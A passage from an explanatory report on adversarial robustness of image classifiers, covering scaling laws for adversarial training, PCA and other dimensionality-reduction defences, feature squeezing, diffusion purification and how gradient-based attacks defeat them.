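To choose the block, they attack some images and estimate how many independent directions each block's output uses. They divide this by the block's internal width and widen the block with the highest result, on the view that it has the least spare capacity. They also use an existing stabilisation method, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The results on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD at 8/255, separate the two ideas:

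| Method | Weights relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 100% | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 74.8% | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilisation only | 100% | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilisation, growth in a fixed order | 100% | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Stabilisation, guided growth (GRAPE) | 78.6% | 82.43% | 56.94% |

Ye and colleagues emphasise that GRAPE gains 5.24 points with 21.4% fewer weights, but stabilisation alone, with no change to the network's size, accounts for 4.35 of those points. Growth adds the other 0.89. The results are for PGD, not AutoAttack. The baseline figure is the best that the network reached on the test images at any time in training. Choosing every row's figure this way would tend to overstate a method's robustness.

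A network can lose a fifth of its weights without becoming less robust. But GRAPE needs about the same computation as ResNet-18 to classify an image, so it saves only memory.

### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of size much more systematically. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and repeated this with images of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the adversarial training loss on test images:

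Loss = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + FID)^κ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and FID measures the quality of the synthetic images, where 0 means a perfect match to real ones. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and κ = 0.16.

A larger network reduces only the first term, and more images reduce only the second. Neither reduces the third, but better images do. A separate fit estimates accuracy under 40-step PGD as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. Accuracy under this attack is about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

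Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the value for their best image generator, the formulas give the following:

| Setting | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| The best network as trained | 73.6% |
| Ten times as many weights | 75.5% |
| Ten times as many images | 76.0% |
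| Unlimited weights and images | 83.7% |
| Unlimited weights and perfect images | 89.8% |

The network's measured AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%, so the first prediction is about a point too low. By this estimate, making a network ten times larger adds only two points at the current frontier, slightly less than using ten times as much data does.

### How large should the network be?

For a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must train on fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a training run takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The usual estimate for language models is 6ND, with D counted in tokens. Two factors explain most of the difference. An adversarial training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions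 in the image, about 146 on average in a WideResNet. Multiplying 6 by 9 and 146 gives 7,884, close to the measured figure.

Minimising the predicted loss under this constraint gives

best N ∝ (computation)^0.48, best D ∝ (computation)^0.52

With ten times the computation, the network should have about 3.0 times as many weights and see about 3.3 times as many images. A simpler method, which picks the best network at each level of computation, gave exponents of 0.56 for weights and 0.43 for images with good synthetic images. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, because adding images helps less when their quality is poor.

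All the methods indicated that the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights using the same amount of computation, which was enough to train it on more than three times as many images. The smaller network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one, and its clean accuracy was almost the same (93.11% against 93.25%).

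The 79-million-weight network won because it saw more data, so its win doesn't show that small networks are more robust. The largest network in the study set the 73.71% record, using more compute. The fit left out networks under 100 million weights that trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest of them did worse than the formula predicted. Very small networks seem to run out of capacity, as Mądry and colleagues' small networks did on MNIST.

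Later results with transformers differ slightly. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 has roughly three and a half times as many weights as their ViT-B/2, but after the same 2,000 passes through the data, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.86 points higher. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of about 1.6 points for a WideResNet. With longer training, ViT-L/2 finished 1.26 points above the best WideResNet after processing about as many images. Greater size again improves accuracy only a little, and the choice of architecture matters about as much as a severalfold increase in weights.

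### The plateau and the spoiled images

The predicted limit of about 90% is far above what any trained network has achieved, so it depends on the fitted curve keeping its shape. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited perfect data, reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. They doubted that even a better network could reach 100%, because some attacks might change an image so much that its label no longer fits.

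To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

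In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, an attacked horse might look like a dog. The other 61% showed nothing recognisable. If AutoAttack can produce such images within the 8/255 budget, the usual assumption that this budget preserves the true class fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set.

Leaving out those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would average 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, close to the predicted plateau. The estimate assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack.

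The close match is probably partly luck. The plateau comes from an extrapolation to perfect synthetic images, while the human figure comes from three colleagues looking at images designed to fool one network. People also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some of the 727 may already have been hard to recognise. The study shows convincingly that some attacked images no longer fit their labels, but the exact share is much less certain.

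### What counts as a failure

The effect of network size may depend on whether we count attacks that change an image's true class. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) studies an exactly solvable problem in which the true class depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. The paper calls an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves that sum unchanged.

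Suppose the true class depends only on the first of two features, but the classifier uses the weights (0.8, 0.6). For the input (1, 0), its score is 0.8. An unrestricted attacker can bring this to zero by moving the input a distance of 0.8 straight towards the classifier's boundary. A consistent attacker can change only the second feature and has to move it by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The better the classifier's weights match the true ones, the further a consistent attacker has to move the input.

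Vilucchio and colleagues then varied the number of features available to an adversarially trained linear classifier. As the number grew, the total error under consistent attacks fell, but the attacks turned a slightly larger share of all inputs from correctly classified to misclassified. The total error is the sum of that share and the error without an attack, so it must have fallen because the classifier made fewer mistakes on unattacked inputs. Both trends reverse when the number of features is extremely large.

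They suggest this may help explain why studies of large networks disagree. Their result is for a linear model, although a trained two-layer network showed the same pattern. It also resembles Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, where widening a PGD-trained network improved clean accuracy by eight points and robust accuracy by only two. The share of images that the network classified correctly when clean but incorrectly under PGD attack therefore grew from about 36% to about 42%.

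### Larger models under masks, fog and colour changes

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report a much larger benefit from size. They tested 36 existing image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion weights, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the images are altered. This rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in weights and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data.

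This study tested models on random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the picture, added objects, noise and fog, and artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. These were not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because their size was not limited and nobody used the model's gradients to find the most harmful change. The results measure how well a model copes with distortions that are the same for every model, while robust accuracy measures how well it copes with the worst changes an attacker can find for that particular model. Zimmerli and colleagues say that tests with gradient attacks are still needed.

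Ordinary training on more varied images can teach a network to recognise a fox behind a pattern of circles. But it gives little protection against an attacker who adjusts every pixel, as Mądry and colleagues found with their wide network.

The effects of size and data are also hard to separate in this sample, because larger models usually had larger training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in weights reduced attack success by 12.5 percentage points and a tenfold increase in data by only 0.5. The models also differ in design and training. DINOv2-G, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images without labels, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, whereas the formula based on size alone predicts about 20% for its 1.1 billion weights. The same formula reaches zero at about 35 billion weights, so it can't hold for much larger models.

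Targeted training could also make up for a network's smaller size. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, with 25.6 million weights, on images with patterns laid over half of them. On one of the hardest patterns, it came about as close to human accuracy as DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many weights. It generalised to new shapes and rotations of the pattern, but not to colours absent from training.

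## How do dimensionality-reduction defences work, and what do they withstand?

Dimensionality reduction shortens the input that a classifier receives. For example, a network might receive 100 numbers computed from the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit. If those numbers keep what distinguishes a 4 from a 9 and lose most of what an attacker changed, the network should be harder to fool. In white-box tests, this defence has given modest protection to simple classifiers and almost none to convolutional networks.

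### Principal component analysis

The usual way to compute the shorter input is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. PCA subtracts the average image from every training image, then computes a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixels varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in the space of images, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the variance of the data along that direction.

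To reduce an image x to k numbers, PCA computes its coordinates along the k directions with the highest variance:

z = Bx

where those directions are the rows of B. Multiplying z by Bᵀ gives an approximate copy of the image. Digits compress well this way. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, kept 99% of the variance in MNIST with 331 directions out of 784.

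A low-variance direction can still help a classifier, but only if the classifier gives it a large weight, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose the score is 0.1a + 10b, where a typically varies by 10 and b by 0.1. Both terms vary by about 1, so they have equal influence on ordinary inputs. An attacker who can move the input a distance of 0.1 changes the score by 0.01 along a, but by 1 along b. Dropping b removes one of two equally influential terms, but it makes the largest change the attacker can cause in the score 100 times smaller.

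Bhagoji and colleagues found this pattern in a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries. After training on MNIST, it had large weights on many very low-variance directions, and the weights tended to shrink as variance rose. The main exception was the highest-variance direction, which had the largest weight because it lines up with the difference between the class averages.

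A network's first layer could in principle learn to ignore the low-variance directions without PCA. Ordinary training does not push it to do so, because those directions improve accuracy on clean images.

### Fewer coordinates also means less signal

The linear digit classifier from the start of this report had 784 weights of size 0.01, and an attacker who could change each pixel by 0.1 could move its score by up to 0.784. If the classifier used only 100 of the pixels, with the same weights, the largest shift would be 0.1.

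However, the discarded pixels also contributed to the score on clean digits, so dropping them helps only when it removes a larger share of the attacker's influence than of the signal. If all pixels contribute equally, a digit that scored 0.7 now scores about 0.09, and the attacker can flip it just as before. If the 100 remaining pixels carry nearly all the signal, the score stays close to 0.7 and the attacker can no longer flip the digit.

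Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can also move a PCA coordinate further than a single pixel. For example, if a PCA direction of length 1 weights all 784 pixels equally, each weight is 1/28. Increasing every pixel by 0.1 then moves the coordinate by 784 × 0.1/28 = 2.8, whereas a coordinate that is just one pixel can move by only 0.1. The number of coordinates is therefore a poor guide to how far an attacker can move them.

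### The two mappings of 2016

Wang and colleagues rejected PCA because it is easy to invert. They expected an attacker to alter the 100 numbers that the network receives and then convert them back into an image. When they tried this, the resulting digits fooled an ordinary network 65.96% of the time.

They concluded that a defence needs a non-invertible mapping, meaning one that takes too much computation to invert or leaves large errors in the reconstructed image. An attacker might then find a damaging set of 100 numbers but be unable to turn it into a picture. They also claimed that such a mapping would stop the gradient from reaching the pixels.

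Their designed linear mapping computes

z = Cx + ω

where ω is random noise. The matrix C stacks PCA directions on top of a second matrix whose columns are highly correlated. The PCA rows preserve information about the digit, and the correlated part is supposed to spoil the reconstruction. In the classification tests, the output had 100 numbers, with between 5% and 95% of them from PCA.

Their other mapping, DrLIM (short for dimensionality reduction by learning an invariant mapping), uses a convolutional network to reduce each digit to 30 numbers. An earlier group had developed it for other purposes. Training works on pairs of images. If D is the distance between the two outputs and m is a chosen margin, the loss for a pair is

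- ½D² if the images show the same digit
- ½ max(0, m − D)² if they show different digits

With m = 1, a pair at a distance of 0.6 has a loss of 0.18 if the digits match and 0.08 if they differ. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes differing pairs to a distance of at least 1. Wang and colleagues hoped that an altered digit would land among the ordinary digits it resembled.

They tested both mappings with FGSM examples computed on an undefended network:

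| Mapping | Error on clean digits | Error on adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
| Designed, 95% PCA, low noise | 2.26% | 35.91% |
| Designed, 25% PCA, low noise | 2.68% | 27.35% |
| Designed, 5% PCA, low noise | 31.01% | 52.12% |
| Designed, 50% PCA, high noise | 4.27% | 26.09% |
| DrLIM, five digit classes only | 3.84% | 13.80% |

The undefended network misclassified 89.81% of its adversarial digits, so both mappings gave substantial protection against this transfer attack. DrLIM had an easier task than the others because it had to distinguish only five digits.

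Wang and colleagues also tested the designed mapping on the digits they had reconstructed by inverting PCA. When at least a quarter of its outputs came from PCA, the mapping reduced the error on these digits to between 11% and 28%. But the digits came from an attack on a different network, and no experiment in the paper computed a gradient through either mapping.

### An attacker doesn't need to invert anything

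The argument for non-invertible mappings assumes that the attacker starts from the compressed numbers and works back to the image. An attacker can instead start with the original image, which they already have, and ask how each pixel affects the final score. For a classifier f(Cx), the chain rule gives

∇ₓ f(Cx) = Cᵀ∇f

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the compressed input. The transpose Cᵀ exists for every matrix, whether or not the matrix has an inverse.

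A mapping from three pixels to two numbers illustrates this. The first number, z₁, is the sum of pixels 1 and 2, and the second, z₂, is pixel 3. The mapping has no inverse because many pairs of pixels have the same sum. Suppose the classifier's score is 3z₁ − 2z₂, and a positive score means the classification is correct.

1. The image (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) compresses to (0.5, 0.4) and scores 0.7.
2. The gradient with respect to the compressed input is (3, −2). Multiplying by Cᵀ gives the pixel gradient, (3, 3, −2).
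3. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM lowers the first two pixels and raises the third, giving (0.1, 0.2, 0.5).
4. This compresses to (0.3, 0.5) and scores −0.1, so the attack succeeds.

Bhagoji and colleagues derive the same gradient for PCA and use it in their white-box attacks. They intended PCA to increase the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial examples, not to make those examples hard to compute.

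The noise in the designed mapping doesn't block this attack. For each draw of the noise, the pixel gradient is still Cᵀ∇f, evaluated at the noisy point, and an attacker can average over many draws. Training on noisy inputs may still make the network less sensitive. With 95% of the outputs from PCA, raising the noise reduced the error on transferred examples from 35.91% to 28.69% but raised the clean error from 2.26% to 3.86%.

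The correlated part of the matrix doesn't prevent inversion. An attacker can ignore those outputs and reconstruct the image from the PCA ones. If 95 of the 100 outputs come from PCA, the reconstruction should be nearly as good as one from 100 PCA outputs, apart from the noise. Wang and colleagues support their claim by showing that the correlated part raises an upper bound on the reconstruction error, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee larger errors. They also measured large errors, but they reconstructed the images by regression on all the outputs, which is probably a poor method.

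They argue that inverting DrLIM is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof replaces the convolutional network with a linear map, G(x) = Wx, and considers how to recover the differences between images from the training loss. This leads to a type of optimisation problem that is NP-hard in general, although particular cases can be easy. For the linear map in the proof, finding an image that produces a chosen output only requires solving a set of linear equations.

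Even a correct proof would not stop the gradient attack. DrLIM is a convolutional network trained by backpropagating gradients through its layers, and an attacker can continue the same calculation back to the pixels to get the gradients needed for the attack.

### Blocking the derivative as well

In *Defending against Adversarial Samples without Security through Obscurity*, Guo, Wang and colleagues also require the mapping to be non-differentiable, so that an attacker cannot pass gradients through it. They chose locally linear embedding, as the group had already done in *Learning Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks* (2016).

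This method finds each image's nearest neighbours in the dataset and works out how to mix them to approximate the image. It then looks for a short list of numbers to represent each image, so that the same mixture of its neighbours' lists still approximates its own. No fixed formula maps pixels to output, and Guo and colleagues argue that this makes the derivative unavailable.

The derivative probably exists almost everywhere. As long as an image keeps the same neighbours, the mixing weights solve a least-squares problem, and the solution normally changes smoothly with the image. The weights jump where one neighbour replaces another. An attacker can also avoid using derivatives, as Square Attack does.

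To simulate an informed attacker, Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the embedding and used the imitation to compute adversarial digits. Under an ℓ∞ budget of at most 0.15, the defended classifier recognised 97.02% of these digits, but only 95.25% of those computed on an ordinary network without the embedding. The better-informed attack also did less damage under the ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Their BPDA technique would be a stronger test, because it runs the real embedding forwards.

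Guo and colleagues mention a hash function such as MD5, which turns any file into a short, scrambled code, as an extreme mapping that satisfies both security requirements. They reject it because a network could not classify the codes accurately. The example also shows that meeting both requirements isn't enough to make a classifier robust. Changing a single pixel gives an unrelated code, so a classifier working from hashes would in effect guess again after every change. An attacker could try tiny changes at random until the guess was wrong, without computing a gradient or inverting the hash.

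### How much protection PCA gives

Bhagoji and colleagues tested PCA against attackers who knew about it. The clearest results are for the linear classifier, because an exact formula gives the strongest possible ℓ2 attack on it. With 80 PCA coordinates, an attacker allowed to change each digit image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 succeeded 19.75% of the time, compared with 99.04% without PCA. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 91.52% to 90.64%.

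The gains were smaller for a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The table shows how often each attack fooled it on digits it had classified correctly:

| Attack | Size of change | Without PCA | With 40 PCA coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, ℓ2 | 1.0 | 41.42% | 16.7% |
| One gradient step, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 72.42% | 39.19% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, ℓ2 | 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% |
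| Carlini and Wagner's attack, ℓ2 | 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 41.64% | 10.14% |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 0.11 | 91.59% | 48.92% |

PCA reduced the network's clean accuracy from 97.47% to 96.71%. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed changes 1.44 times as large as without PCA to fool the network 90% of the time. PCA also helped with data other than images. One linear classifier recognised activities such as walking and sitting from 561 smartphone measurements. Reducing these to 70 PCA coordinates cut the success rate of attacks of size 0.5 from 77.3% to 48.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

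Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a gentler alternative called anti-whitening, which keeps every direction but shrinks the low-variance ones:

z = Λ^(c/2) Uᵀx

Here the columns of U are the PCA directions, Λ contains their variances, and c sets how strongly the mapping shrinks the low-variance directions. With c = 2, the single-step attack of size 1.5 succeeded 34.42% of the time, slightly less often than against the 40 PCA coordinates. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 97.32%. This mapping removes no dimensions yet works just as well, so the protection seems to come from making the classifier rely less on low-variance directions.

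### Convolutional networks gain almost nothing

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) repeated the neural network experiment with 26 networks, which used between 9 and 784 PCA coordinates. The most robust network used 25 coordinates, and fooling it required nearly three times the average change needed to fool the network that used all 784.

But PCA only partly made up for the weakness of the fully connected design. The fully connected network with PCA was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, and it was less accurate. An undefended convolutional network had 99.5% clean accuracy, while the PCA networks with more than 25 coordinates had at least 97%.

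A convolutional network can't use PCA coordinates directly, because it detects patterns among neighbouring pixels and the coordinates aren't arranged spatially. Carlini and Wagner therefore converted them back into full-size images before classification. The network was 99% accurate with at least 25 coordinates, but no more robust than one given the original images. Bhagoji and colleagues had found only a marginal improvement with a convolutional network, and suggested that PCA removes local detail that such networks use.

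This also casts doubt on the idea that adversarial changes mostly lie in low-variance directions. Carlini and Wagner fooled networks without using those directions, so attacks may use them when they are available but don't depend on them.

*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that heavy compression destroys the detail needed to classify images. It instead proposes dimensionality reduction for novelty detection, in which a program learns what one class looks like and flags anything else. This task needs less detail, so compression may remove an attacker's changes with less harm to performance.

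### Detectors based on PCA

Hendrycks and Gimpel used PCA to detect adversarial images rather than to classify them correctly, after noticing that adversarial digits have unusually large weights on the low-variance components. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as one of their three early detectors. Another examines the classifier's output probabilities, and the third examines how noisy an image looks when a network reconstructs it from the raw scores.

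Carlini and Wagner reproduced the PCA result on MNIST and traced it to the edges of the pictures. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger square, so the border pixels are nearly always black. The last 74 components mostly describe these pixels and contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Ordinary attacks brighten the border slightly, which clearly changes those components. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and unmodified images. On MNIST, they evaded the detector by changing only the first k components.

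Another detector applied PCA to a network's internal signals and accepted an image only if it passed every test in a series. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the first test detected 62% of adversarial digits but also flagged 37% of ordinary ones. False rejections accumulated across the tests, so the full detector rejected 92% of ordinary digits and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Feature squeezing

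In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reduced the number of possible inputs without changing the number of pixels. One of their squeezers limits each pixel to fewer brightness levels, and another smooths the image by combining nearby pixels, so many slightly different images become identical. The system classifies both the original and the squeezed image and flags the input if the two sets of predictions differ too much. Xu and colleagues reported high detection rates against leading attacks of the time, with few false alarms.

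Rounding removes a small change to a pixel unless the change crosses a threshold between two levels, and then rounding magnifies it. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values from 0 to 255 to the nearest of 16 levels, spaced 17 apart. An attacker with the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel can push 240 of the 256 possible values over a threshold, which changes the rounded value by 17. On MNIST, by contrast, rounding to black or white works very well.

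An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a change that makes the network give the same wrong answer to both versions of the image. He, Wei and colleagues used adaptive attacks in 2017 to defeat combined defences, including feature squeezing.

### Sparse PCA

When a PCA coordinate depends on every pixel, an ℓ∞ attacker can make many small pixel changes that add up in that coordinate. Sparse PCA makes each coordinate depend on only a few pixels. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares standard and sparse PCA on MNIST, keeping about 5% of the weights in each sparse coordinate.

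Five per cent of 784 pixels is about 39. If a sparse coordinate weights 39 pixels equally and its direction has length 1, changing each pixel by 0.1 moves the coordinate by about 0.62, compared with 2.8 for a coordinate spread over all 784 pixels.

Steunou and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a linear classifier with weights u on the compressed input Wx. If its score is on the correct side of the threshold by a margin m, no ℓ∞ change smaller than

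m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

can alter the answer. For a margin of 1 and a single coordinate with weight 1, the guaranteed radius is 1/28 = 0.036 with the dense coordinate and about 0.16 with the sparse one. The advantage disappears if sparsity reduces the margin by the same factor.

Their argument for sparse PCA is weaker for the ℓ2 norm, where ‖Wᵀu‖₂ replaces ‖Wᵀu‖₁. They say zeros in W make this smaller, but they also require every row of W to have length 1. Ordinary PCA has perpendicular rows of length 1, which already gives the lowest worst case for ‖Wᵀu‖₂ relative to the size of u. Sparse PCA can match that worst case but can't improve on it, so any ℓ2 benefit must come from the weights or margins that the classifier learns.

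Steunou and colleagues attacked a small neural network that classified inputs reduced to between 100 and 200 coordinates. They used FGSM, 40-step PGD, a 20-step attack with momentum and the gradient-free Square Attack. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, accuracy on MNIST was above 95% with sparse PCA and below 80% with ordinary PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to random guessing with ordinary PCA. The gap was even wider under the multi-step attacks.

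They also trained networks to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Sparse PCA again did better, but only slightly under Square Attack. The results from gradient attacks may therefore exaggerate its benefit, although both mappings are differentiable and contain no randomness that would obviously mislead PGD. They didn't test a network without PCA, so the results don't show whether either version improves on an ordinary classifier. A comparison with a convolutional network would be especially useful, since PCA didn't help convolutional networks on MNIST.

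### Purification

Carlini and Wagner compressed images of digits and then restored them to full size, which in effect moved each image onto a flat surface fitted to the data. Purification does something similar with a generative model, which can learn a curved surface that fits natural images much better. It doesn't reduce the size of the classifier's input, but like dimensionality reduction, it depends on an attacker's changes lying mostly outside the surface.

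Defense-GAN is closest to dimensionality reduction. It uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). Given an input x, the defence searches for the z that makes G(z) most similar to x, then classifies G(z). Every image the classifier receives therefore comes from a surface with no more dimensions than z has numbers.

This helps only if the classifier is reliable on the whole surface near x. Athalye and colleagues showed that it isn't by finding adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN itself generates.

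DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to the input to mask the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack without erasing the object in the picture. Because the process is random and has many steps, an attacker has to compute gradients through all the steps and average over many runs.

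DiffBreak, a toolkit for attacking such defences, was presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It corrected errors in how earlier evaluations had computed those gradients, and its developers found that purification was much less robust than reported. They also showed that an attack can steer the diffusion model itself, so that the purified image is adversarial.

They criticised earlier tests for purifying each adversarial image only once, since a real attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If each run independently has a 70% chance of giving the right answer, the chance that ten runs are all right is under 3%. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness, but the researchers designed another attack that defeated the vote.

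### How many dimensions does a class fill?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also theorise that high dimensionality causes adversarial examples, but they mean the dimensionality of the set of images that a network assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. For the class "cat", it contains every possible image that the network labels as a cat with more than 90% confidence, including images that look like noise to a person.

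To sample the set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many dimensions the samples fill, mainly with the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances that PCA finds in the samples. Four equal variances give 4. Variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.6, because one direction dominates. A low ratio therefore doesn't mean that a few PCA coordinates would reproduce the images accurately.

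CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. The sets differ enormously in dimension:

| Images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one class | about 10 |
| Images an ordinary network assigns to one class | about 3,060 |
| Images the most robust networks assign to one class | about 250 |

A different method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for natural photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network. The pattern also held for larger images. The images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, accepted as bedrooms filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The images it accepted for a prompt of random letters filled about as many.

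Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set filling so many dimensions must pass close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. In a simplified model where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term that matters only when d is large. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid fills all 3,072 dimensions.

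Among 18 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower-dimensional and further from random noise. Samples from the most robust networks occasionally looked like a recognisable horse, dog or deer, but only for classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions.

The correlation is strong, but the geometric model explains only part of it. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attacker with the usual 8/255 budget can move an image by at most 1.74. Reducing the set from 250 dimensions to 20 raises the squared distance given by the formula only from 470 to 509. If distance in this model determined robustness, the best current networks would have little left to gain, yet attacks still fool them on many images. None of the networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so adversarial training could be reducing it and improving robustness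 for separate reasons.

The claim that robustness requires low-dimensional sets also can't hold for every task. For example, a classifier could separate very dark images from very bright ones by their average brightness. Each class would fill every dimension, because any pixel can vary a little without changing the answer. But if the dark images average 0.1 and the bright ones 0.9, an attacker has to shift the average by 0.4 to reach the midpoint. Recognising animals may well be different, since no simple average separates cats from dogs.

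Salvatore and colleagues' theory doesn't support compressing the input either. If a fixed linear mapping reduces a CIFAR-10 image to 100 numbers, changes to the image in at least 2,972 independent directions don't affect those numbers. Within the allowed pixel range, such changes leave the network's classification and confidence the same, so the set of images it classifies as cats still fills nearly the whole space. To shrink that set, a network has to detect when an image stops looking natural and lower its confidence, and it can't do this with information that the compression has removed.

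## How do the three approaches compare under the same attacks?

Dimensionality reduction has protected simple digit classifiers about as well as early adversarial training did against attacks computed on another network. Adversarial training has a much stronger record against attacks computed on the defended network itself. But few researchers have tested the two side by side, and most who did gave one of them an easier test.

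### The 2016 comparison

In their paper on non-invertible transformations, Wang and colleagues computed FGSM examples on an undefended MNIST network and gave them to each defended one:

| Defence | Error on clean digits | Error on adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | 89.81% |
| Adversarial training | 2.13% | 25.06% |
| Linear mapping, best of ten settings | 4.27% | 26.09% |
| Linear mapping, worst of ten settings | 37.10% | 55.29% |
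| DrLIM, five digit classes only | 3.84% | 13.80% |

Adversarial training beat the linear mapping at all ten settings, on both clean and adversarial digits. Only DrLIM, the convolutional network that reduces each digit to 30 numbers, did better. Wang and colleagues emphasise that DrLIM's error was 44.93% lower than adversarial training's.

But DrLIM only had to tell five digits apart, while the adversarially trained network had to distinguish all ten. Random guessing is wrong 80% of the time with five classes and 90% of the time with ten, and a distorted 3 can't be misclassified as an 8 if 8 isn't one of the classes. Wang and colleagues don't say how the adversarially trained network would have done on the same five digits.

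The choice of attack probably favoured the mappings too. The adversarial examples were computed on the undefended network, which was the ordinary version of the adversarially trained one. When Wang and colleagues computed them on a different ordinary network, the adversarially trained network's error was only 16.33%. The networks that classified the mappings' output received 100 or 30 numbers instead of 784 pixels, so they probably had less in common with the network under attack. If so, 16.33% is the fairer figure to compare with the mappings, and DrLIM's lead shrinks to less than three percentage points, with half as many classes to tell apart.

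Neither mapping faced an attack computed on its own network, the test that raised the adversarially trained network's error to 78.10%.

DrLIM seemed less confident than the ordinary network when it was wrong. On eight adversarial digits that DrLIM had mapped to the wrong region, the ordinary network was more than 97% confident in its wrong answers, while DrLIM was less than 66% confident. A system could use low confidence to reject doubtful inputs, but eight selected digits are very little evidence, and an attacker who knew about the rejection rule could try to create examples that DrLIM misclassifies with high confidence.

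### Giving the attacker more information

In the obscurity paper, Wang and colleagues compared distillation, adversarial training and locally linear embedding, the neighbour-based mapping. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy on adversarial MNIST digits, first when the attacker used an ordinary network and then, after the arrow, when the attacker used one trained like the target.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ0 attack |
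|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 98.46% | 87.06% → 34.43% | 96.22% → 12.60% | 47.36% → 8.43% |
| Adversarial training | 98.77% | 89.09% → 33.94% | 96.23% → 14.44% | 84.33% → 8.89% |
| Locally linear embedding | 98.19% | 95.25% → 97.02% | 96.59% → 97.45% | 86.12% → 87.49% |

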